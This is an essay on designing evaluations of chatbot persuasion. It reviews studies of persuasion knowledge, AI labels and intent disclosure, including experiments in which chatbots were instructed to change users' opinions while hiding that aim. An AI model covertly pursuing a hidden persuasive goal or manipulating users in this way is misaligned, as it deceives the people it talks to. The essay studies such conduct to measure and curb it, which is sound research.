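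The different kinds of understanding were only loosely related, and the developers advise scoring them separately. A viewer may know that the drinks company paid, but not that it hopes people will associate the scene's charm with its product. *A closer investigation of dispositional persuasion knowledge of sponsored content* (2024) looked for subgroups with different levels of this knowledge, which is more useful to an evaluator than a single average.

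A flaw of the understanding scales is that participants can get a top score by strongly agreeing with every statement. The developers tested both true and false statements about why brands appear and how they influence people, but dropped the false ones because they did not fit with the rest.

The recognition task avoids this because one of its three clips contains no advertising. On average, 92% of people judged that clip correctly, 82% spotted a prominent brand and 62% spotted a subtle one. Asking a general question worked much less well. When the developers asked people whether they had ever seen advertising within blogs, video games or television programmes, 77% said yes, but only 43% could describe sponsored content correctly, and many described ordinary commercials. The developers suspected that people had misunderstood the question and left it out.

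### Why confidence is a poor stand-in for skill

The six-item self-rating may be misleading because people who feel immune to persuasion may still be susceptible to it, even though the scale takes only a minute and seems plausible.

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught people to distinguish advertisements that used a genuine authority from those that used a fake one, such as an actor posing as an expert. In the last of their three experiments, some participants rated an advertisement with a fake expert, then had to look back at their answer and see that the advertisement had fooled them. Others only heard that such advertisements could fool them. The training produced the most resistance in the first group.

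People can know about a tactic and fail to use that knowledge because they think the tactic works only on others. Such people would agree that they can see through sales gimmicks, which is a good reason not to label high scorers on a self-rating "knowledgeable". The experiment changed people's sense of vulnerability rather than comparing people who already differed in confidence, so it doesn't show that confident people are easier to persuade in general.

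Confidence may still be worth measuring separately. In *A Metacognitive Model of the Effects of Susceptibility to Persuasion Self-Beliefs*, Chang (2017) proposes that people's beliefs about how persuadable they are influence how advertising affects them, by changing how easy it feels to be persuaded. If so, two equally skilled people could respond differently to the same chatbot because one thinks she is gullible.

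### Testing the skill itself

The alternative is a test with right and wrong answers. In *Supporting the Personnel Selection of Salespeople*, Balázs and Hidegkuti (2016) built one in Hungarian. Participants read short scenes and judge whether statements about each scene are true.

In one scene, an elegant young man knocks on a door and offers the householder a free fridge magnet. She says she has no fridge. He talks about the dangers of being overweight, gets her to sign a petition, and finally offers her a health product at a reduced price. One statement about the scene is that many people would feel they owed him something for the magnet. Another is that there is no fridge in the house, which tests whether the reader realises that she may have said this just to make him leave.

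In pilot studies with 540 students, scores on this test mostly correlated only weakly with other measures, including the self-rating by Bearden and colleagues. Noise in the early versions could explain some of this, but we would also expect weak correlations if confidence and skill are different things. In the main study, 79 salespeople showed more persuasion knowledge than 188 students. That is encouraging, although the salespeople were about eleven years older on average, and part of the test seems to measure how agreeable people are.

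For chatbots, a more direct test would have participants sort excerpts from conversations into tactics and fair arguments. Suppose there are ten of each. The score could be

share of tactics labelled as tactics − share of fair arguments labelled as tactics.

Someone who flags eight of the ten tactics and two of the ten fair arguments scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Someone who flags all twenty scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as someone who flags none. On a test made up only of tactics, a person who distrusts everything would get full marks.

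Writing the excerpts is harder than scoring them. For example, participants need to see the real stock figure to label "only two left in stock". The answer key also needs care, because it makes little sense to mark a participant wrong on an example that experts and laypeople don't agree on. When Akbulut and colleagues asked both groups to label difficult examples of manipulative cues, the two groups agreed no more than expected by chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.046, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

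Using only examples that experts agree on solves this. But if those examples are all blatant, nearly everyone will do well, and the test will separate only the weakest participants from the rest. The best examples are ones that experts agree on but ordinary people often get wrong, and finding them takes a pilot study.

Even a good sorting test probably overstates how well people will recognise tactics in a real conversation, because participants are told to look for them and a chatbot's users have no particular reason to. The score is better treated as a measure of what people can recognise when they are looking.

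### Facts about the topic and the feeling of knowing them

Topic knowledge can be measured with a quiz or by asking people how much they feel they know. The two often disagree.

Tormala and Petty (2007), in *Contextual contrast and perceived knowledge*, had all the students in an experiment read the same message promoting Brown's, an invented department store. Beforehand, the students read about a different store, with detailed descriptions of either one or six of its departments. Those who had read about one department felt they knew more about Brown's (5.6 against 4.2 on a nine-point scale) and liked it more. The effect was similar in a second experiment, where students first read about a car instead of another store.

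The correlation between how much students felt they knew about Brown's and how much they could recall was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.17 in the second, which was too small to distinguish from zero. How much they felt they knew still predicted their opinions of the store, and recall added nothing to the prediction once that feeling was taken into account.

These students were judging what they had just learned from a message, not what they had known for years. Still, someone who has just failed a quiz on inflation may answer a question like "How much do you know about investing?" more humbly than they would have five minutes earlier, so it is safer to ask about felt knowledge before giving the quiz.

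A quiz should cover the claims the chatbot is likely to make. The finance quiz in Google DeepMind's evaluation tested general principles such as compound interest, which may not help anybody judge a particular fund. If the chatbot sells headphones, a good question would be whether noise cancelling works as well on nearby voices as on the drone of an engine. Participants should have a "don't know" option, so fewer of them guess, and they shouldn't see the correct answers until the study is over.

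### Knowledge, opinions and interest

People's knowledge of a topic, their opinions about it and their interest in it don't always go together. Someone can know a great deal about mobile phones and have no opinion of a brand that launched yesterday. Many voters have firm views on a policy whose details they couldn't describe. A person who worries constantly about her health may be badly informed about supplements. An evaluator who measures only one of these traits may credit it with an effect that another caused. For example, knowledgeable participants might resist a chatbot because they can check its claims, because they made up their minds long ago, or because they care enough to argue.

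Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, show why the distinction between knowledge and opinion matters. They combined 54 sets of results from experiments in which some participants were told that a message came from a credible source and others that it came from a dubious one. The table shows how much more persuasive the credible source was right after the message, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

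| | Low or moderate topic knowledge | High topic knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No existing opinion | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Existing opinion | 0.33 | 0.24 |

A source's credibility mattered most when people had neither an opinion nor much knowledge. Knowledge made a statistically significant difference only among people without an existing opinion. The largest effect faded quickly, from 0.75 to 0.35 at follow-up. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that people use the source as a shortcut when they have nothing better to judge by.

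These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, coders estimated what participants knew and whether they already had an opinion, largely from the topic, rather than testing or asking them. For example, they counted a message about gun control as an attempt to change an existing opinion and an advertisement for a fictitious product as an attempt to create a new one, but those topics also differ in other ways. Second, the analysis left out studies in which participants failed to notice that one source was more credible than the other, so its results describe what happens when people do notice.

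If the pattern holds for chatbots, beliefs about the AI should matter most in experiments with invented products. Google DeepMind's health studies may be an example, since no participant could have had a prior opinion of the two fictitious supplements. Participants also rated the chatbot much less knowledgeable about health than about public policy (2.8 versus 4.3 out of 5 when it wasn't instructed to manipulate). This might help explain its weak results on health, although participants gave these ratings, too, after the conversation.

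Most persuasion experiments already ask participants to rate their opinion from 0 to 100 before the conversation. The rating doesn't show whether they had an opinion before being asked. A score of 50 might come from someone who has weighed both sides for years or someone who has never thought about the subject. People will also rate a supplement they have only just read about. Evaluators should add a question about whether participants had a view before the study and how strongly they held it. One or two questions about how much the subject matters to them would measure their interest.

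### Do AI literacy scales help?

Studies of chatbots often include a scale of AI literacy or trust in AI. Judging by the ones in Google DeepMind's evaluation, these scales don't measure what people know about AI persuasion.

Akbulut and colleagues used parts of an AI literacy scale by Wang, Rau and Yuan. Participants rated themselves on statements such as "I can distinguish between smart devices and non-smart devices". Other statements covered how easily they learn to use AI products and whether these products make them more efficient at work. None of the statements were about influence. An office worker who drafts every email with a chatbot could score highly without having considered that a company might tell its chatbot what to recommend.

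The evaluation measured trust with an attitude scale, which included statements such as "I believe that AI will improve my life" and one about whether AI threatens humanity. The answers describe how people feel about AI in general. An enthusiast may know exactly how a sponsored chatbot works, and a pessimist may be worried about AI harming humanity rather than about being persuaded. Trust could well influence how people respond to a chatbot, but it should be reported as trust rather than as knowledge of persuasion.

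The rest of the survey has similar gaps. In the health studies, participants rated how much they think about their health, which is closer to interest than to knowledge. The policy studies had no test of topic knowledge, and none of the nine studies included a persuasion knowledge scale. The paper gives no separate results for high and low scorers on any of the survey's scales.

An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge of AI persuasion will probably have to write the questions. True-or-false statements could include these:

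- A company can instruct its chatbot to favour certain products without telling users. (True)
- A chatbot can change its arguments in response to what a user says about themselves. (True)
- When a chatbot praises a question, it has compared it with other people's questions. (False)

Google DeepMind's own experiments prove the first, since they depended on a hidden goal. Anyone using such questions should pilot them and check that they predict something, such as performance on the sorting test. These questions also make asking beforehand much riskier, because they practically reveal what the study is about.

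### Asking without putting people on guard

Participants who rate their ability to see through sales gimmicks, then chat with a friendly shopping assistant two minutes later, will probably look for gimmicks. In Friestad and Wright's terms, the question may have prompted the change of meaning that the evaluator wanted to observe. The measurement would then understate the chatbot's effect on people who had not been warned. It could instead overstate that effect if participants who have just called themselves hard to fool become less careful.

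Some evidence suggests that measuring this knowledge changes it. When 293 people saw the same clips or blog posts again after five weeks, their average recognition score on the sponsored-content scales rose from 2.34 to 2.60 out of 3. The scales' developers attributed the rise to learning from the first test. This suggests that a test can still affect recognition more than a month later, although the material was identical both times and the scores did not measure persuasion.

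Evaluators have three main remedies.

**An earlier survey** can put the persuasion questions to participants weeks before the experiment, ideally in what looks like an unrelated study. This gives suspicion time to fade, and the scores can't reflect anything the chatbot said. It costs more, and some people won't come back, though more than nine in ten of those invited did in the sponsored-content study. Scores on those scales, except recognition, were fairly stable over the five weeks, with correlations above 0.57. An early score is therefore still informative, if somewhat out of date. If the survey includes a sorting test, its examples should not resemble the conversation to come.

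The evaluator can hide a few persuasion questions among many **filler items** about shopping, television or travel. This is easy to do and makes the purpose harder to guess, but participants still read about sales gimmicks shortly before the conversation. If the fillers contain a lot of detailed information about something else, the experiments by Tormala and Petty suggest that the chatbot's message may also seem less informative by comparison. All participants should get the same fillers.

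**Randomised question order.** Half of the participants answer the persuasion questions before the conversation and half afterwards, with a control group in each half. This measures how much asking first changes the chatbot's effect, but doesn't prevent the change. If the chatbot shifts opinions by 9 points more than the control when the questions come last, and by 7 points more when they come first, asking first has reduced the effect by 2 points. But people who answer last may have learned about persuasion from the chatbot, so their scores are less useful for dividing them into groups.

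I would expect the earlier survey to be the best choice for most evaluations, provided that the evaluator also checks whether it worked.

A simple check is to leave the persuasion questions out of the earlier survey for a random quarter of participants. If the chatbot then influences that quarter much more than the other participants, the questions have put people on guard, and the result for those who weren't asked is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect on people who haven't been warned.

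## Varying what participants believe about the AI

People who think chatbots serve their makers' interests may also be better informed or more stubborn than others, so an evaluator can't isolate the belief's effect just by measuring who holds it. The evaluator has to induce the belief in randomly chosen participants, so that they and the rest are otherwise alike on average.

Persuasion knowledge builds up over years, so it is hard to give to participants in this way. Their beliefs about the AI are easier to change, because most people know little about the particular chatbot they are using and researchers can tell them more in a sentence or two on the screen.

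### Identity, intent and interest

For a chatbot that recommends headphones, participants might read any of three notices:

- **Identity disclosure:** "You are chatting with an AI."
- **Intent disclosure:** "This AI is trying to get you to choose the Model A headphones."
- **Interest disclosure**, which tells people who stands to gain: "The maker of Model A pays this shop for every pair it sells."

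Each can be true without the others. A health service's chatbot may argue openly for vaccination although nobody profits from it, and a shop may earn the same commission on every pair of headphones and have no reason to favour one. But a participant who reads that the maker pays the shop will probably guess that the chatbot favours Model A, so an evaluator who discloses only the interest may also change beliefs about intent.

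Showing every combination of the three notices takes eight groups. Adding one notice at a time takes only four: no notice, identity, identity and intent, and all three. Comparing each group with the previous one shows what each notice adds to the ones before it, but not what it would do alone.

The notices should be true wherever possible. The simplest honest way to create different beliefs is to tell some participants a fact and withhold it from the others until the debrief.

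### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of disclosing a chatbot's identity with disclosing its intent. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 UK adults for their opinion of one of 60 policies. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot's prompt, taken from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, told it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

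All three randomly assigned groups (arms) used the same chatbot. The control arm saw a plain chat window. Participants in the label arm first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.

Participants in the intent arm saw the same card, but it also named the position the chatbot would argue for and listed the kinds of evidence it would use. The card stated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and to hide this goal, and it quoted those instructions. The banner during the chat included the words "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

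| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Wrote an explicit disagreement in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The label had almost no effect on the shift, while the fuller disclosure cut it roughly in half. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference between the intent and label arms at 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

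A difference that isn't statistically significant may be real but too small for the experiment to detect, so it doesn't show that a label has no effect. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. They set that threshold at 3.7 points in either direction before collecting data. They then tested whether the true difference was above −3.7 and whether it was below +3.7, and the data supported both. The estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08.

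The choice of limit matters because a reduction of 3.7 points would be about 29% of the shift in the control arm, which a regulator might well consider worthwhile. However, the result was more precise than the test required, and the interval includes reductions of only up to about 16%.

The people who saw the intent disclosure seem to have used it. On average, they scored 0.71 points higher than the label arm on a three-item persuasion knowledge scale that ran from 1 to 7. The scale measured situational knowledge, about the conversation they had just had. They also reported more counterarguing (0.49 points), such as looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments, and found the conversation more manipulative (0.62 points). Their anger did not rise significantly.

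Part of the rise in persuasion knowledge is unsurprising, because one item measured whether participants thought the chatbot was trying to influence their opinion, and they had already read on the card that it was. The disagreements in the chat are better evidence of a change in behaviour, because nobody had told participants to argue. But only a minority expressed disagreement, and most conversations were short.

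People in the intent arm also found the campaign's methods less acceptable than people in the label arm did, and supported stronger penalties against the campaign.

### What the halving does and doesn't establish

The intent disclosure told people the chatbot's aim, its list of methods and that it had been instructed to hide the aim, so the experiment can't show which part had the effect. The concealment alone could matter a good deal. A shopper may not mind that a salesman wants to sell her a coat, but she might object if she learned that the manager had told him to pretend otherwise.

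Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which the earlier experiments had found strong persuasion, with original effects between 10.1 and 21.3 points, so the 12.6-point shift overstates what a chatbot would achieve on a typical policy. The disclosure had a similar effect on the more persuadable and less persuadable halves of the list, so the selection is less likely to have produced the result. All participants were UK members of one online panel, and they talked to one model with one style of persuasion.

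Every arm included a chatbot, so the 12.6 points are a change over time rather than a difference from people who had no conversation. Some of that change might have happened anyway, for example because people answer differently when they see a question twice. This affects the claim that persuasion fell by half, but not the 6.8-point difference between the arms. A fourth arm with an unrelated conversation would measure how much of the change happens without persuasion.

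An automated fact-checking procedure classified 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate. People who read the disclosure were therefore resisting largely accurate information from a chatbot that hid its purpose. The experiment didn't test the disclosure against flattery or false deadlines.

Participants saw the disclosure once, on a page they couldn't skip. This made it more likely to work, since they might pay less attention to the hundredth such notice. But they also had to complete two rounds of chat, which gave the disclosure less chance to protect them than it would have in a real campaign, where people could leave after reading it.

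The figure of 6.3 points also describes people who *saw* the disclosure, and some of them didn't take it in. At the end of the survey, 79.1% of the intent arm correctly recalled it, while 1.4% of the label arm remembered an intent disclosure they had never seen. If the disclosure affected only the people who could recall it because they had seen it (77.7%), its effect on them was

6.66 ÷ 0.777 = 8.57 points.

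(The 6.66 and the 6.8 above come from slightly different models.) The assumption is debatable, since people may respond to a warning during a chat and forget it by the end of a survey. But it lets evaluators adjust fairly for inattention without removing inattentive people from one arm.

### Why the AI label did so little

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that participants already knew the information on the label. In the control arm, which had no label, 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% remembered seeing a label.

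This explanation is incomplete, because labels can fail even when they do tell people something new. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) had 1,601 Americans read a short AI-generated message supporting a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told a third that an "expert AI model" had generated it and another third that a human policy expert had written it. The rest read it without a named author.

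Without a label, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. With the AI label, 94.6% believed an AI had written it. The label changed what people believed about the author, but the average shift in opinion differed from the unlabelled arm by only 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Messages with the human label shifted opinion by 1.04 points more than those with the AI label, but that difference could easily be chance.

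This result is hard to interpret because the word "expert" might have added back credibility that the word "AI" took away. The messages were also factual, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that people may accept factual arguments whoever makes them. A label might reduce an AI's persuasiveness more if the AI relied on personal stories, since it has no personal experiences to describe.

The researchers also checked whether the label's effect depended on five characteristics, including prior knowledge of the policy and experience with AI. Only age mattered, with older people responding less well to the AI label than to the human one. Because this was the only positive result among the five characteristics, and a fairly weak one, it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on it.

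Earlier research seemed less favourable to AI authors. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, and another in which people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities. Both findings concern people's judgements of the messages. People can rate an argument lower because an AI wrote it and still be swayed towards its conclusion, so evaluators should measure the change in opinion directly.

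Labeling content as AI-generated can matter when the content's origin is itself evidence. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there, whereas an argument for a flood barrier can be just as good whoever wrote it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two experiments on social media posts in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

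### When people think the AI is human

If an identity label affects a conversation at all, the effect should be largest between people who believe they are talking to an AI and people who believe they are talking to a human. Creating these different beliefs requires deception, and two recent experiments had conflicting results.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. A chatbot then argued against it. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. These drops did not differ significantly between participants who were told "AI" and those who were told "expert".

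The word "expert" only implied that the partner was human. In comments at the end, 45% of participants in the expert arm clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people also dropped out of the expert arm (47.5%, compared with 42.7% in the other arm). Dropouts can undo random assignment, because the people who stay in one arm may be more patient or more trusting than those who stay in the other. Boissin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no effect of the label.

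Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, ran a similar experiment about COVID-19 with people who had negative views of the vaccine. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI, and gave others a backstory that presented the chatbot as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To keep up the pretence, they added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the experiment only during office hours. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human one.

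However, the researchers excluded 87 people in the human arm who doubted that their partner was human. The AI arm had no equivalent exclusion. People who see through a false backstory may also be harder to persuade, and removing them from one arm would then make the human label look better than it was. The statistics in the paper imply that about 182 people remained in that arm. If the 87 doubters had not changed their minds at all, the average drop across everyone in the arm would have been

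(182 × 13 + 87 × 0) ÷ 269 = 8.8 points.

That is much closer to the AI's 7 points. The assumption is deliberately harsh, and the doubters resembled the others in age, education and initial belief. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

The difference may still be real. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and people who already distrust official health advice might see a chatbot as another official source. For now, an AI's identity seems to matter little for factual arguments about politics, but it could matter more for health or for audiences who distrust AI.

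### What this means under Article 50

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonable person. The Act describes that person in the same terms that EU consumer law uses for the average consumer.

When 98% of an unlabelled group recognises the AI, providers could argue that the exception applies. But the law firm William Fry notes that the exception is narrow under the European Commission's guidelines. Evaluators who want to predict a chatbot's effect on users in the EU should therefore normally show the identity notice to everyone, including the control arm, and randomise only what else people learn.

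Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators could borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they use personal data to target people. Their experiment supports disclosing intent and instructions together, but it doesn't show what naming a sponsor would add, because the researchers gave everyone the same description of the campaign.

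### Giving people beliefs about motives

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) told each participant, at random, that a mental health chatbot was caring, manipulative or without motives. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people took part. Half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

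Participants didn't always believe what they read about the chatbot. Of those told that it cared about them, 88% believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. A small difference between this last group and the others could therefore mean that suspicion has little effect, or that most of the group never became suspicious.

People who thought the AI cared also wrote more positively, the AI replied more positively, and the pattern grew stronger as they talked. A participant's belief about the AI can therefore change what it says, even when it has no information about what the participant read.

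More recent work shows how to create opposing beliefs without lying. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the idea that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing. Before the chat, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party. Others read a reworded version with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Altman has given money to both sides, so the researchers could show Democrats and Republicans different facts that were all true.

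In the control arm, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The warning about training data reduced that change by 23%, and the version that also mentioned Altman reduced it by 28%. Since these figures are close, the information about Altman may have added little. People who read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more. A separate group read a general warning that AI can be biased, with no direction given. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general one did.

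These warnings are closer to interest disclosure than to intent disclosure. Participants learned which side the AI and its maker might favour, but not what the chatbot would try to make them believe in the conversation. About three quarters of the persuasive effect remained when participants were warned.

Telling people about a technique may have less effect. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on their heart rate and pupil size and had instructions to adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through.

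Before participants knew about the data, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data than when it didn't. After they knew, the difference was only 0.33 points, and ratings were lower overall. But their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by about as much as before. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but couldn't tell how.

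Everyone had the undisclosed conversations first, because people can't forget what they have learned, so the lower ratings later might reflect tiredness, boredom or the disclosure. Wei and colleagues found a sudden drop at the halfway point, which fits the disclosure better than gradual tiredness, but they say that only a comparison between different people could separate the two. With 24 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on opinions.

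In one of the later conversations, participants knew that the chatbot could sense their signals, but it received none. This part of the design is worth copying because such a comparison lets an evaluator separate the effect of a technique from the effect of believing that the AI is using it.

### Why some disclosures of interest fail

Telling shoppers that a chatbot is promoting products may not be enough to protect them from its persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with an AI bookshop in which a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a promoted book only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

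Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on earlier advertising research to argue that a disclosure works when it reveals an intention people hadn't already assumed. Shoppers expect shops to promote things, so they may learn nothing new from a "Sponsored" label. This is plausible, but people in the study's control arm also showed some awareness of persuasion. They averaged about 4.6 on the persuasion knowledge scale (midpoint 4), compared with 5.2 in the intent arm. If new information explains the halving, it was probably more specific than the fact that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

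Several other explanations are possible, and so far nobody has tested them against each other:

| Possible reason the intent disclosure worked | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| People learned that the chatbot was hiding its aim | Disclose the aim with and without the instruction to hide it |
| People could recognise the methods because they had read about them | Disclose the aim with and without the chatbot's instructions |
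| People thought the persuader's interests conflicted with their own | Say that the seller earns commission on every sale, or only if the buyer keeps the product |
| People had an earlier opinion to return to | Use the same disclosure for a familiar product and an invented one |
| People gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted | Measure a choice with real consequences, or ask again weeks later in a separate survey |

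The conflict of interests seems a promising candidate. A sponsored book can still be good, so a reader who knows about the sponsorship has no particular reason to reject it. But partisans who read that an AI favours the other side may expect it to mislead them.

The idea that people need an earlier opinion to return to is less certain. Someone who rated a policy at 40 before the chat can decide to stay at 40, while a shopper who hasn't chosen a book has nothing to go back to. But in the experiments that Kumkale and colleagues combined, a source's credibility mattered most to people who had no existing opinion, which suggests the opposite. An evaluator could test this by using the same disclosure on topics where participants already have an opinion and topics where they don't.

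### Running the experiment

The model's input should not reveal which arm a participant is in. Otherwise the model might adapt, for example by dropping the flattery when the user has read a warning, and the evaluator would be comparing different chatbot behavior as well as different beliefs. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr displayed the disclosures in their survey software and sent only the conversation to the server that ran the model.

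They then checked the transcripts. The chatbot's opening messages were about the same length in every arm, and it made about two factual claims per message throughout. It revealed its instructions in one conversation and declined to argue for the policy in five. Conversations with failures like these should stay in the main analysis, because warier users may be more likely to provoke them. A second analysis should leave them out.

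Even if the model isn't told which arm a participant is in, the participant may reveal it. Someone may type "I know you've been told to change my mind", and the model will respond to that. In a test of a real product, this is part of the disclosure's effect, since real users would do the same. An evaluator who wants to measure only how people interpret the same words should use fixed messages, as Gallegos and colleagues did, though the result may not apply to a live conversation.

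After the final opinion question, participants should say who they think they were talking to, what it was trying to achieve and who would benefit. An open question should come first, because a list of options may suggest answers. Participants can recall a notice without believing it, so recall and belief need separate questions. Participants who give the "wrong" answer should stay in the main comparison. Removing them only from the arm that read a particular story would create the same problem as in the COVID-19 experiment.

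The control arm needs the same questions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr learned only from these questions that nearly everyone in that arm had recognised the AI without a label, and that almost a third falsely remembered one. Some of the 97.8% of the label arm who correctly recalled the label must therefore be people who would have reported one without seeing it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans in the control arm were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party, so there were fewer Republicans left for the warnings to persuade of this.

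## Measuring whether participants notice the attempt

Someone can know a great deal about persuasion and still miss an attempt aimed at them. A test before the conversation measures what participants are able to recognise, and an on-screen notice establishes what the evaluator told them, but evaluators need to measure separately whether participants noticed the attempt during the conversation. Consumer researchers have found that recognition depends on how obvious the persuader's motive is, how busy the person is and how wary they were to begin with.

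### Obvious motives and busy customers

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied when people suspect a salesperson of an ulterior motive. They proposed that people do so only when the motive comes to mind easily or they have enough spare attention to work it out.

Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes a study in which a salesperson flattered a customer either before or after a purchase. Flattery before a purchase has an obvious motive, but flattery afterwards could be friendliness. Some participants were in the customer's position and others only observed. When the flattery came before the purchase, both customers and observers grew suspicious and thought the salesperson less sincere. When it came afterwards, customers were less suspicious than observers.

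Campbell and Kirmani attribute the difference to how busy the customers were. A customer has to follow the conversation, think about the product and decide what to say next, which leaves little attention for the salesperson's motives. But the customers, unlike the observers, also received the compliment, and people like to believe compliments. Comparing the two groups can't separate these explanations.

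A better test keeps everyone in the same position and distracts a random half. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004) did this with questions about intentions in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*. Asking people how likely they are to do something can change whether they do it, and hardly anyone thinks of such a question as persuasion.

In the first experiment, students said how likely they were to floss in the coming week. Some saw only the question. Others also saw a line below it naming a sponsor, either the American Dental Association or an invented trade group, the Association of Dental Products Manufacturers. A week later, students who had seen only the question reported flossing 10.0 times, compared with 6.4 times among students who hadn't answered it. Students reported flossing 8.3 times when the sponsor was the dental association,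 but only 1.8 times when it was the trade group. The students who saw the trade group's name seem to have taken the question as a sales tactic and reacted against it.

The second experiment added a distraction by having half of the students count their own blinks while they read and answered the question. When the trade group was the sponsor, undistracted students flossed 1.9 times and distracted students flossed 4.9 times, compared with about 2.7 times among students who hadn't answered the question. The distracted students behaved much like students who had seen no sponsor.

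The distracted students had probably read the sponsor's name. In a small pretest for a third experiment, 79% of distracted students could pick the sponsor out of a list, compared with 86% of the others. With only 28 students, the pretest could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it suggests that people can notice who is behind a message without considering what that sponsor wants. An evaluator who asks only whether participants remember a disclosure would count these people as informed.

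The sizes of these effects are somewhat doubtful because the participants were marketing students in fairly small groups, and it seems unlikely that one line of text cut flossing by more than two thirds. The effect of distraction is more credible because it also appeared in the third experiment, where an assistant secretly recorded which snack each student took. After a question from an organic growers' group about fatty foods, 78% of undistracted students chose cookies over rice cakes, compared with 40% of distracted students.

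### Wary people and ambiguous claims

In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, Kirmani and Zhu (2007) asked 129 students to write about either their hopes or their duties, because thinking about duties tends to make people more cautious. The students then saw an advertisement that cited a study of picture quality to promote an invented camera, the Calan. The table shows how much they liked the brand, out of 7.

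| Claim in the advertisement | After writing about hopes | After writing about duties |
|---|---|---|
| *Consumer Reports* found it better than named brands such as Canon and Kodak | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| *Consumer Reports* found it better than "the leading brand" | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The maker's own study found it better than "the leading brand" | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Caution made a difference only to the middle claim, which is ambiguous. "The leading brand" might make good cameras, or the company might have left out the brand's name because its cameras aren't good. The cautious students were also more likely to write down suspicious thoughts about this claim, such as a question about which brand it meant.

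In a second study, some students first read a news story, unrelated to cameras or advertising, about a chief executive who had invented his company's profits. Among students who had written about their hopes, reading the story lowered liking for the brand from 3.6 to 2.4. Participants could likewise notice manipulation more often in an evaluation run during the week of a big AI scandal than in one run a month earlier, especially if the tactics are subtle.

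These students weren't necessarily better at spotting manipulation. Nothing in the advertisement showed that the ambiguous claim was misleading, so the cautious students may have recognized a trick or doubted an honest company. A recognition measure has to distinguish between the two.

### Participants are busier than the people who read their transcripts

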